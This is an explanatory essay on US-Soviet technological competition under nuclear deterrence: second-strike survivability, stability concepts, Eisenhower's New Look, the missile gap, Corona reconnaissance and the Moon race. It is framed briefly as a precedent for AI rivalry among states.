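# Technological competition under nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, and its use as a precedent for AI

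## What did nuclear deterrence settle, and what did it leave open?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1990. For most of that time, each country could have devastated the other with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Neither country ever fired a nuclear weapon at the other, but they kept competing in rockets, satellites, tanks, guided bombs and computers, and some of these contests affected the nuclear threat. Proposals for managing rivalry over artificial intelligence now draw on this history, most explicitly Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

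### From monopoly to rough parity

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and it had more weapons for many years afterward. Michael Gerson, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), counts 428 American weapons against 25 Soviet ones in 1951, and 1,169 against 120 in 1953. In November 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb. Such weapons use the fusion of light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The 1958 essay *Coexistence and Ideology* estimated that a few dozen would cause tens of millions of casualties in a country the size of Russia or the United States.

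In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and used a rocket of the same family to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A missile could travel between the Soviet Union and the United States in about half an hour, while a bomber needed many hours. The United States led in the early 1960s, but the Soviet Union then built missiles in large numbers. By the 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, which officials called parity. Austin Long's *Variable MADness* (2025) dates the ability of each side to ruin the other, whoever struck first, to the mid to late 1960s. A university teaching page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, gives 1968. Since neither side ever launched a nuclear attack on the other, any such date rests on a judgement about how many weapons would have survived one.

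Their early nuclear lead did little to reassure American officials. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that shaped much of early Cold War strategy, warned that two large atomic arsenals might act as "an incitement to war". The CIA estimated that same year that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952, when the American stockpile was still many times larger by Gerson's counts. Officials feared a surprise attack. Pearl Harbor was less than ten years in the past, and having more bombers would not help a country that lost them on the ground.

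### What is left after the first blow

Gerson recounts that two books of 1946 had already taken opposite sides on this. Bernard Brodie thought of atomic bombs as a threat to cities, and saw little use in a surprise attack if the victim could retaliate in kind. William Borden expected each side to attack the other's air bases, and thought the winner would be whichever destroyed the other's means of retaliation. Strategists later called this counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than on its cities.

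In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) treated the disagreement as a question of quantities. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points in very strong shelters, any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Rovere's ten thousand missiles were hypothetical and far more than the Soviet Union had in 1958, but Wohlstetter's argument didn't depend on that figure. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate.

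Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and an attack destroys 90% of them, leaving 100 for retaliation. If better sensors let the attacker find and hit 99%, only 10 are left. Increasing the attacker's success rate by a tenth has reduced the retaliation by nine-tenths.

| Missiles before the attack | Share destroyed | Survivors | Arriving, if half the survivors fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 50 |
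| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 50 |

The last row shows that making up for the damage by numbers alone would take ten times as many missiles. The last column is included because survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order to fire, have the range to reach enemy territory, get past active defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

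The move from 90% to 99% can come entirely from non-nuclear technology. A satellite can fix the position of a missile silo more exactly, a better guidance computer can shrink the miss distance, or an underwater microphone can pick up a submarine. This is the main reason ordinary-looking competition in electronics could matter to nuclear deterrence. It could also help the defender by improving warning and communications.

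It is harder to say how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Most people would think the threat of ten hydrogen bombs on ten cities sufficient, but Wohlstetter thought modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten bombs tolerable. Even if he was too optimistic, two countries may both be able to retaliate without either being able to destroy the other's society. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the stronger condition that each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

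*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, argued that nuclear deterrence could make both sides secure at once, much as if defence had the advantage, even though neither could defend its cities against a nuclear attack. Deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than 1% of national output. If one side spent heavily on trying to disarm the other, its rival could offset the effort by spending much less on protecting its weapons. Neither side gained by striking first in a crisis.

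The nuclear competition continued, although the theory of mutual assured destruction (MAD) implied that it should die down. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* describes how American governments in the second half of the Cold War bought weapons that could destroy protected Soviet missiles, planned for a protracted nuclear war, and funded the command systems and surveillance to fight one, while negotiating limits with Moscow in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Believers in MAD mostly blamed domestic politics, saying that the armed services and hawkish factions had prevailed over the national interest. Green argues that the stalemate was more delicate than the theory assumed. Whether the effort was worthwhile is a separate dispute, but officials acted as if MAD might not last.

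### Two kinds of stability

Strategists borrowed the word "stability" from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. In nuclear strategy, the word has at least two meanings. Crisis stability means that neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side has an incentive to build more or newer weapons in response to the other's. According to Gerson, writers of the late 1950s usually had only crisis stability in mind.

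For arms races, Jervis asks whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on offence. For crises, he asks whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike or to absorb the other side's blow. Often both answers favour offence or both favour defence, but they can differ.

Take Minuteman, the American missile of the 1960s. Its predecessors, Atlas and Titan, burned liquid fuel, and loading it could take longer than a Soviet missile's flight. Minuteman used solid fuel, could launch quickly and sat in dispersed, hardened silos, so an American president had less reason to fire early for fear of losing the force. That helped crisis stability. But a land-based missile can hit silos as well as cities. A Soviet planner looking at a thousand Minutemen could not tell insurance from preparation for a first strike, and had a reason to build more in reply. (How far Minuteman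 really drove the Soviet build-up is another matter; Soviet leaders had other reasons to want equality.)

A treaty can limit the number of missiles and still leave each side with more reason to strike first. For example, a treaty might hold each side to 1,000 silo missiles but set no limit on warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, and an attacker needs two to be confident of destroying a silo, firing everything would destroy at most 500 of the other side's missiles and leave the attacker with none. If each missile instead carries ten MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), 200 missiles can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 800 missiles in reserve. Both sides have kept to the treaty and neither has a reason to build another silo, but each now has much more to gain by striking first.

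### Why cautious states still raced

The planner has trouble telling whether a rival is arming as insurance or preparing to attack. This is a case of the security dilemma that Jervis analysed, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The dilemma can arise even when no state is an aggressor. It is worst where attack has the advantage and where the weapons that protect a country are also the ones it would use to invade or disarm another.

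Missile submarines seemed to let each side deter the other without an arms race. One side's submarine missiles were of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so each side could buy as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Hunting submarines required anti-submarine forces, which a state that wanted only to deter could do without. But Jervis pointed out that the US Navy needed anti-submarine ships and aircraft to keep the Atlantic open in a European war, and that the same equipment might find Soviet missile submarines. He thought separating the two missions would be difficult but possible.

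Later research suggests that deterrence was less secure for the Soviet Union than it looked. Long, drawing on work by Owen Cote, says that Soviet missile submarines remained vulnerable even in protected waters near home, while the Soviet navy could not threaten American ones. Using Soviet and Western archives and interviews, he argues that by the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared they could not maintain mutual assured destruction. A reader's reply beneath Long's essay disagrees, saying that Moscow could easily have kept a sufficient retaliatory force but was strained by its wish to match the United States. According to the reply, Soviet leaders feared that Americans might believe a nuclear war was winnable. Soviet leaders were afraid in both accounts, but for reasons that would call for different remedies.

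Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, distinguished races in numbers, where each side adds more of the same forces, from races in quality, where each side replaces old kinds of weapon with new ones. He likened a race in numbers to a marathon, which the side with more resources and determination tends to win. Such a race takes a growing share of national wealth, and governments have to stir up public hostility to justify it, until war may seem preferable to continuing. He likened a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes. The loser of one dash could hope to win the next, retiring old weapons offset part of the cost of new ones, and the rivals tended towards equality. Huntington concluded that races in quality were less likely to end in war, and that one between Washington and Moscow might even be a desirable form of competition.

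His evidence from the nuclear age was that the Soviet delay kept shrinking, from four years for the atomic bomb to ten months for the hydrogen bomb and none for long-range missiles in 1957. The ten-month figure makes his case look stronger than it was, because the Soviet device of August 1953 was not yet a full two-stage hydrogen bomb. The first Soviet two-stage bomb came in November 1955, three years after the American one. More seriously, the tendency to equality did not last. By Long's account, the Soviet Union competed well enough while output of steel and missiles was decisive, but fell behind in quiet submarines, stealth and technical intelligence when output no longer was.

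Wohlstetter, writing in the same year as Huntington, had in effect identified a deeper problem, which is that equality doesn't protect either side if both forces are vulnerable. Two countries with 1,000 exposed missiles each are evenly matched, but each has a strong reason to fire first. So a race in quality may be calmer than a race in numbers and still, at some point, produce a weapon that makes a crisis more dangerous.

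### The smaller wars

Everything so far concerns a nuclear attack on a homeland. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out that a firm nuclear stalemate may make conflict at lower levels safer to start, a problem now known as the stability-instability paradox. If neither side would dare to begin a nuclear war, a threat to begin one over a limited attack is hard to believe. The United States faced this problem mainly in Western Europe, which it had promised to defend and where the Soviet Union had more troops and tanks. In the foreword to *Strategic Stability*, Thomas Schelling recalls that some analysts worried about "too much stability" for this reason, and says the issue seemed to disappear after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

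Kenneth Waltz, another theorist of nuclear deterrence, rejected the inference. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he argued that a large conventional (non-nuclear) army gives no advantage against a nuclear power, because using it risks a nuclear strike. Who is right depends on how likely leaders think a small war is to become nuclear. The more likely they think it is, the more the danger deters small wars too, and the less the balance of conventional forces matters.

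The historical evidence for the stability–instability paradox is not decisive. *Stability–instability paradox* (2021), an encyclopedia-style entry, lists proxy wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. It also reports a 2009 statistical study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* which found that nuclear weapons prevent large wars and allow more small ones. Korea is a poor example, because the war began in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and there was no firm nuclear stalemate. No war of any size broke out between the opposing armies in Germany, where the paradox should have worried planners most.

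A new technology could affect nuclear deterrence by changing the incentive to strike first, the incentive to build weapons, or the chance of a smaller war becoming nuclear, and a single advance could raise some of these and lower others. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap guided missiles had returned the advantage to the defender. Jervis compared a $20,000 missile with a $500,000 tank, but noted that later studies had cast doubt on the idea. If the early analyses were right, such missiles could help an outnumbered army in Europe hold its ground without nuclear weapons. Accurate guidance in a longer-range weapon aimed at silos or command posts would give both sides more reason to strike first.

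## Why did Eisenhower rely on nuclear weapons, and why did that stop working?

In the early 1950s, the West's armies in Europe were outnumbered and had no cheap guided missiles to make up the difference, so Western governments could either raise more soldiers or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At first they planned to raise more soldiers. In February 1952 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance of the United States and Canada with most of western Europe, met in Lisbon and set a goal of about 96 divisions by 1954, counting reserves, with very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers in each. European economies were still recovering from the Second World War, and within little more than a year the allies had scaled the plan back because it was too expensive.

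Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded NATO's forces, became president in January 1953. His administration called its defence policy the New Look. Watson (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1953-1954*, describes it as a shift towards nuclear striking power at the expense of balanced conventional forces, with fewer troops and more firepower. Pentagon officials and analysts named it the "First Offset" about sixty years later, when they were looking for precedents for a new technology programme. An offset strategy uses a technological advantage to make up for an opponent's greater numbers. The New Look fits that definition, but the definition leaves out how much Eisenhower worried about money.

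### Soviet divisions and American deficits

According to the journalist Peter Grier in *Air Force Magazine* (2016), the CIA estimated at the time that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions for a war in Europe and could bring up another 125 within a month. The United States had 29 active Army and Marine divisions worldwide and about seven in reserve. American divisions were larger and better equipped, so the United States didn't need to match the Soviet Union one for one, and later estimates of Soviet strength were considerably lower. But officials in 1953 planned with the figures they had. In NSC 162/2, the secret policy statement that Eisenhower approved that October, the National Security Council (1953) judged that NATO could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning Western Europe.

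Defence spending was already almost 14% of American national output. Taxes were near their wartime peak, but the government still ran a $9.4 billion deficit in fiscal year 1953. The Truman administration had left proposals that Eisenhower thought would cost about $20 billion more.

His advisers disagreed about whether this was dangerous. National Security Council (1953) minutes of 7 October record a long argument over whether the country was threatened only by Soviet power or also by the economic damage of resisting it. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, thought the country could bear the burden for one year but not for ten. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had written that the Soviet threat must be met even if doing so changed the American way of life. Eisenhower answered that Americans could beat the whole world if they were willing to adopt Hitler's system.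 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, strongly opposed putting a balanced budget first and blamed that doctrine for the Hoover administration's failure. The Council settled on a sentence that gave the United States two tasks, to meet the Soviet threat and to avoid seriously weakening its economy or institutions in doing so.

Eisenhower had expert advice that the economy could bear the cost. That summer he had set up Project Solarium, in which three teams argued for different strategies towards the Soviet Union. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953) summarised the case of Task Force A, which defended a strengthened version of the existing policy of containing Soviet expansion. The task force put the long-run cost at about $40 billion a year or somewhat more, thought the country could carry that for ten years or longer, and recommended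 keeping taxes at least as high as they were. Eisenhower chose containment but wanted it cheaper. By Grier's figures, defence spending reached its low point in fiscal 1956, at $42.5 billion, or 9.7% of national output. The two sums may not cover quite the same programmes, but Eisenhower seems to have spent roughly what the task force had said the economy could bear. Whether the economy could also have borne 14% for a decade was never tested.

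### As available as other munitions

A large lead in nuclear weapons made the savings possible. Grier gives 841 American warheads at the end of 1952 against an estimated 120 Soviet ones. American factories were adding several hundred a year, and allied countries around the Soviet Union provided bases for American bombers. One aircraft with one bomb could now destroy a city, while defending Europe with infantry took hundreds of thousands of soldiers who had to be paid and fed every year.

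In NSC 162/2 the Council therefore called for "massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power", and ruled that in a war the United States would treat nuclear weapons as being as available as other munitions. It kept that rule secret. Several members also wanted to bring American divisions home from Europe. Humphrey said that if the country had to fight, it should fight a new type of war, not an old one. Eisenhower agreed that the divisions had gone to Europe as an emergency measure, but he thought an abrupt withdrawal would destroy European morale, and Dulles feared that the alliance would collapse. The Council dropped a paragraph on withdrawal in case it leaked, but recorded its sympathy with the idea.

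Dulles explained the policy to the public on 12 January 1954 in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (Dulles 1954). He compared it to the way people in a town lock their doors but rely on the police instead of posting an armed guard in every home. He said that no local defence could by itself contain the land power of the Communist countries, so the United States would depend mainly on a capacity to retaliate instantly "by means and at places of our choosing". Newspapers called this massive retaliation, and most people took it to mean that the United States might answer even a local, non-nuclear attack with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or China, though Dulles did not go quite that far. He gave cost as a main reason for the policy, although he had resisted the Treasury three months earlier.

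The services did not share the cuts equally.

| Service | Active-duty strength, mid-1953 | Active-duty strength, mid-1957 | Change | Share of defence appropriations, 1954–57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army | about 1,530,000 | about 1,000,000 | −35% | 22% |
| Navy | about 790,000 | about 680,000 | −15% | 29% |
| Air Force | about 980,000 | about 920,000 | −6% | 47% |

According to Grier, the Army had lost about 40% of its funding by 1958, while the Air Force, which flew the bombers, hardly shrank and received more than twice as much money as the Army.

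NATO followed in December 1954, when its governments approved a planning paper, MC 48. Under it, commanders were to assume that both sides would use nuclear weapons from the start of a major war, though governments kept the decision to use them for themselves. The plan still required many soldiers, because ground forces were to hold the attackers as far east as possible while nuclear strikes destroyed them. Condit (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956*, records that NATO missed its MC 48 force goals in both 1955 and 1956, and fell further short when France sent troops to North Africa.

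Many of the strikes would have used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against armies and airfields near the fighting rather than cities in the enemy's homeland. The US Army sent its first atomic cannon to Germany in 1953, and short-range rockets and missiles followed. Planners hoped these weapons would favour the defender. An attacker has to mass troops and tanks to break through a front, which makes them an easy target for a nuclear weapon.

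Some of the weapons were of doubtful use but may still have deterred an attack. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, later reviewed two that the Army developed in the 1950s for Europe: a nuclear demolition charge and the Davy Crockett, a small launcher for a nuclear warhead. Both proved almost useless in American exercises, yet Soviet officers became convinced that they were highly effective.

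### Carte Blanche

In June 1955 NATO rehearsed a nuclear air war over Europe in an exercise called Carte Blanche. According to the Canadian Civil Defence Museum's *1 Air Division*, it ran from 20 to 27 June, involved about 3,000 aircraft and was the largest exercise NATO had yet held in Europe. One allied tactical air force, working with American strategic bombers, opposed another. The Canadian air headquarters moved all its service personnel into tents and disused fortifications for the week. *Air Defender 23 and its predecessors*, a history by the German armed forces, counts 12,347 sorties by airmen from eleven nations.

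The two sides simulated 335 nuclear strikes. Isegoria's *Tactical nuclear war, Wykeham-Barnes concluded, favored the aggressor* (2025) recounts that someone leaked the results to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, and that 268 of the strikes, four in every five, were in West Germany. West Germany had both the airfields an invader would want to destroy and the roads on which NATO would want to stop the invasion. Exercise officials estimated 1.7 million Germans dead and, as The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO’s First Glimpse* adds, 3.5 million wounded, together about a tenth of West Germany's population at the time.

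These figures depend on the umpires' assumptions about where the bombs fell and how many people were nearby. The Bundeswehr history describes both German states as entirely reduced to rubble, which is more destruction than the casualty estimate implies, since on that estimate roughly nine in ten West Germans would have been unhurt. But 335 weapons were a fraction of what a real war might soon have involved, since by 1960 the United States kept about 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

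Air Commodore Peter Wykeham-Barnes, chief of staff of the allied air forces, told the press that tactical nuclear war favoured the aggressor. If he was right, the planners' hope was misplaced, because the defender's nuclear weapons would be on aircraft at known airfields, where the side that moved first could hit them. The defender would again face the problem of surviving a first strike, on a smaller scale and with much less warning.

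West Germany had joined NATO the month before. Its government was about to raise twelve divisions, which General Matthew Ridgway, the US Army's chief of staff, had told the Council were indispensable to the defence of Europe. West Germans now had reason to ask what would be left for those divisions to defend, and polls showed growing opposition to nuclear weapons.

### Chicago for Berlin

Critics attacked the threat of massive retaliation within weeks of Dulles's speech. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), reprinted by Teaching American History, argued that nuclear retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly or a vast superiority in the weapons, and asked what would happen once the other side could retaliate too. It also argued that cutting conventional forces would narrow the president's choices. Faced with a small attack, the United States could previously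 have done nothing, resisted locally or used the bomb. With fewer troops, it would more often have to choose between doing nothing and using the bomb. The essay counted at least fifteen references to cost in the speech, and remarked that even an endless Korean War would be cheaper than an atomic war.

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made the credibility argument more systematically later in 1954. He argued that a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and that Soviet leaders would judge American intentions by American conduct. The United States had just fought for three years in Korea without using a nuclear weapon. If Moscow defied the threat, Washington would have to back down or start a war that might destroy American cities. Kaufmann wanted forces that could respond to an attack on the same scale. In 1957 Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, proposed limited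 nuclear war as an option between retreat and all-out war, with smaller weapons and restraints that both sides understood. The estimates from Carte Blanche suggested that even a limited nuclear war would devastate Germany, and within a few years Kissinger himself favoured larger conventional forces.

The Army objected partly because it was taking most of the cuts in soldiers and money. But General Maxwell Taylor, who succeeded Ridgway as its chief of staff in 1955, also believed, according to Grier, that the country would face many kinds of crisis and needed many kinds of force to deal with them. Officers like Taylor asked whether the United States would risk the destruction of Chicago to defend Berlin.

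Eisenhower replied that limited war against the Soviet Union in Europe was an illusion. He had commanded the Allied invasion of Europe, and in May 1956 he told Taylor directly that he expected any serious fight with Moscow to escalate until one side used nuclear weapons. He thought an army built for a long non-nuclear war in Germany would be expensive and would prepare for a war that would not happen. It might also lead both sides to think they could safely start one. He preferred to convince Soviet leaders that any war would be nuclear, so that they would never start one.

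Eisenhower and his critics disagreed partly because he was asking whether a nuclear threat would deter the Soviets, and they were asking whether an American president would carry it out. Suppose Soviet leaders valued the capture of West Berlin at 1 and counted the harm from an American nuclear attack as 1,000. Seizing the city would be worth the risk only if they put the chance of an attack below about one in a thousand. Even a doubtful threat could therefore deter them, and hydrogen bombs increased the harm they had to fear, though the prospect of Soviet retaliation made an American attack less likely. But once Berlin had fallen, an American president would have to decide whether to retaliate and risk losing Chicago as well. Europeans' security depended on that decision. Denis Healey, British defence secretary in the 1960s, later said that it took only 5% credibility to deter the Russians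 but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

The threat of nuclear retaliation was also less effective at deterring small moves than at deterring invasion. A blocked road or a seized village might never be worth a nuclear war, and each one that went unanswered would make an American response to the next seem less likely.

### The Soviet reply comes within range

The Council had foreseen much of this before Dulles spoke. NSC 162/2 predicted that once both countries had plenty of bombs and the means to deliver them, probably neither could prevent major retaliation. It added that as general war became more devastating, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". The Council adopted the policy anyway, trusting that American technology would stay ahead.

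In October 1953 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told the National Security Council that the Soviet Union could launch an atomic attack the next day if it used everything it had, though its bombers would have had to fly one-way missions. In 1954 the Soviet Union displayed a jet bomber, the M-4 Bison. By the end of that year the Council's planners, in a draft of *Basic National Security Policy*, described Soviet progress toward "nuclear plenty" as part of the greatest peril the United States had ever faced. Condit records that in 1955 the Joint Chiefs believed Soviet military strength was growing faster than earlier intelligence had predicted. The Soviet missile test and Sputnik followed in 1957, along with American fears of a "missile gap".

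Some of the danger was imaginary, since the Bison used too much fuel to be a practical intercontinental bomber and the Soviet Union deployed only a few. As the 1960s approached, American warheads still outnumbered Soviet ones by about ten to one. Eisenhower was counting on that lead, but it mattered less than he needed it to, because even a few dozen Soviet hydrogen bombs getting through would have been a catastrophe.

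The policy weakened gradually. By the mid-1950s, Dulles had heard so many allies doubt America's promise to defend them that he began to agree with the Army. Grier cites the biographer Evan Thomas, who found that confidential National Security Council papers from 1955 and 1956 described something close to flexible response, the doctrine of matching the response to the attack. The Kennedy administration adopted that doctrine in 1961. Eisenhower accepted the new wording but not the larger army it implied.

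The New Look did reduce spending, and no Soviet army attacked Western Europe. In 2015 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, said that it had provided credible deterrence "without question". But the absence of a war doesn't show how much nuclear weapons restrained the Soviet Union. In 1953 the Council thought a deliberate Soviet attack improbable before mid-1955, partly because of American retaliatory power and partly because Stalin had just died and there was unrest in eastern Europe.

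In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, essentially accepted the American reasoning of 1954 and declared that the Soviet Union would rely on its missile forces instead of its traditionally dominant army (Glantz 2014, *Reagan and the Soviet Union*). Most of his senior officers were appalled, and they objected still more in 1961, when the United States turned to flexible response. Khrushchev's reforms had left the Soviet Union with no option except all-out nuclear war, and many of the officers thought the Americans were ahead in finding ways to keep a war non-nuclear. Their opposition contributed to Khrushchev's fall in 1964, and his successors began rebuilding the means to fight in Europe without nuclear weapons.

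## What did the space race change in the nuclear balance?

When Khrushchev declared in 1960 that the Soviet Union would rely on its missile forces, it had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. By the middle of that year it had four launchers for them, while American intelligence expected 35. Khrushchev could bluff on that scale partly because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite.

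The term "space race" covers several contests that used the same rockets. The United States and the Soviet Union built long-range missiles to carry nuclear warheads, put cameras into orbit to look for each other's missiles, and sent people into space largely to impress the rest of the world. The R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, also launched Sputnik in October 1957 and carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, in April 1961. The United States also used converted missiles to launch spy satellites and its early astronauts. People at the time often took success in one contest as proof of strength in another.

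### A good rocket and a poor missile

A warhead flying from the Soviet Union to the United States leaves its rocket at about 7 kilometres a second, and it would stay in orbit at a little under 8 if it were travelling level with the ground. A rocket that can send a heavy warhead between continents can therefore usually put something lighter into orbit. The R-7 had plenty of capacity to spare for the 184-pound Sputnik because Sergei Korolev, its chief designer, had built it around the heavy hydrogen bombs of the early 1950s, and it carried a warhead of about 6,000 pounds.

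That size made the R-7 a poor weapon. It burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at −183 °C, so crews couldn't keep it fuelled, and preparing one for launch took many hours. It also needed an enormous open pad with its own railway, which an enemy could easily find and destroy, so it added little to a Soviet second-strike capability. It was also inaccurate. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a forecast from the same period, predicted that half the early missiles would miss by more than 5 nautical miles and that only about 30% of the system would work reliably. That might be enough against a large city but not against a protected missile site.

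The Soviet Union deployed four R-7 launchers at Plesetsk and concentrated on a smaller successor. Weapons and Warfare quotes Khrushchev as admitting years later that the R-7 had been "only a symbolic counterthreat".

### The missile gap

The American public could see Sputnik but not Soviet launch pads, and even government analysts could see few of the pads. In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the CIA judged that Soviet missile development had extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. It defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles and expected Moscow to seek a force that size as fast as it could.

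In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), written by two CIA officers, records that the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact. That August a panel of outside experts noticed that there had been 25 Soviet test launches, not the 30 to 40 they had predicted, and concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme. The intelligence agencies' next estimate, approved in February 1960, adopted that view but still forecast hundreds of launchers.

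| Middle of | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Soviet leaders had decided not to deploy the R-7 in large numbers, but the analysts behind the forecast didn't know this. Their reasoning was sensible, because Soviet engineers kept testing the missile, and a country usually stops testing a missile once it has decided against deploying it in large numbers. In February 1960 the head of the CIA's missile branch reported that nobody had yet identified any Soviet launch sites for intercontinental missiles.

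Each service also had an interest in how many missiles the Soviets were thought to have. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists earlier forecasts for mid-1961 of 50 Soviet missiles on launchers from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. A Soviet lead would have justified more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, at the expense of the Army and Navy. Self-interest can't fully explain the overestimates, though, because even the Army and Navy forecast was about twelve times too high.

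Politicians used the missile gap for their own ends. Senator Lyndon Johnson held hearings on it, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

### Film from orbit

The best early evidence came from the U-2, an American spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. U-2s had photographed only part of the country when a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. The replacement was Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958.

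Corona used film because Eisenhower's advisers doubted that a satellite could yet transmit pictures with enough detail. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* explains, a Thor rocket, a medium-range missile, lifted an Agena spacecraft with cameras that worked from about 100 miles up. The exposed film wound into a capsule, which separated at the end of the mission, slowed itself with a small rocket, and fell into the atmosphere behind a heat shield. An aircraft trailing hooks caught the capsule over the Pacific as it descended by parachute.

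None of the first thirteen Corona satellite missions returned a photograph, although the thirteenth, a test without film, returned its capsule. The fourteenth, launched on 18 August 1960, brought back 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. That was about a fifth of the country, and more than all the U-2 flights together had covered.

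The first cameras could distinguish objects about 40 feet across, which was too coarse to study a missile but good enough to show roads, railways and launch pads. Analysts learned what launch sites looked like at the Soviet test ranges and searched for the same layouts elsewhere. (Later Corona cameras could distinguish objects of 5 to 7 feet.)

The correction took another year. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), cut this to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force dissented again, preferring about 50. Shortly before, views had ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to another State Department document. The September estimate also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the eventual figure was 91.

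The National Reconnaissance Office credits Corona with dispelling the missile gap, but Parkinson and Potter also credit spies and intercepted communications. By September the agencies thought they had good coverage of only a little over half the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely to be. That was enough to rule out hundreds of launchers, but not to determine the exact number.

The same estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of NATO targets in Europe. So Khrushchev's missile threat was real for West Germany and much weaker for the United States. The small intercontinental force could still destroy several American cities, but the agencies thought it posed only a limited danger to American nuclear forces.

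This reassured the United States but worried the Soviet Union, whose few intercontinental missiles stood in the open at fixed sites that the Americans were now finding. During the Berlin crisis that September, White House aides studied how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet long-range force. Kennedy did not adopt the idea, but the study would have made little sense if the missile gap had been real. In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead. The following year Khrushchev sent some of his plentiful medium-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. His shortage of long-range missiles was probably part of the reason, though historians disagree about how much it mattered.

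Corona helped crisis stability by calming American fears of a surprise attack, but it may also have hurt it by revealing where Soviet missiles were. Hardened silos and missile submarines later made that exposure less dangerous.

### Why go to the Moon?

Crewed flight had much less to do with the nuclear balance. Kennedy wanted a visible success after Gagarin's flight on 12 April 1961 and the defeat a week later of an American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He asked Johnson, now his vice president, for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win".

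The United States chose a Moon landing as its goal because the Soviet Union led in large rockets. The Soviet Union might soon put several people into orbit, or send a crew around the Moon, with rockets not much larger than those it already had. Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who led American rocket development, advised that a landing would require about a tenfold improvement on existing Soviet rockets. Both countries would have to build a new rocket, and the United States had more money and industry to do it with. On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

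Kennedy privately told the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation in 1962, "I am not that interested in space" (Joslyn Barnhart, *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, 2022). He thought NASA should not be spending that kind of money unless it was going to beat the Russians. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised that major achievements in space brought prestige even if their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion. American spending on space peaked at more than 4% of the federal budget, compared with 43% for defence in 1965.

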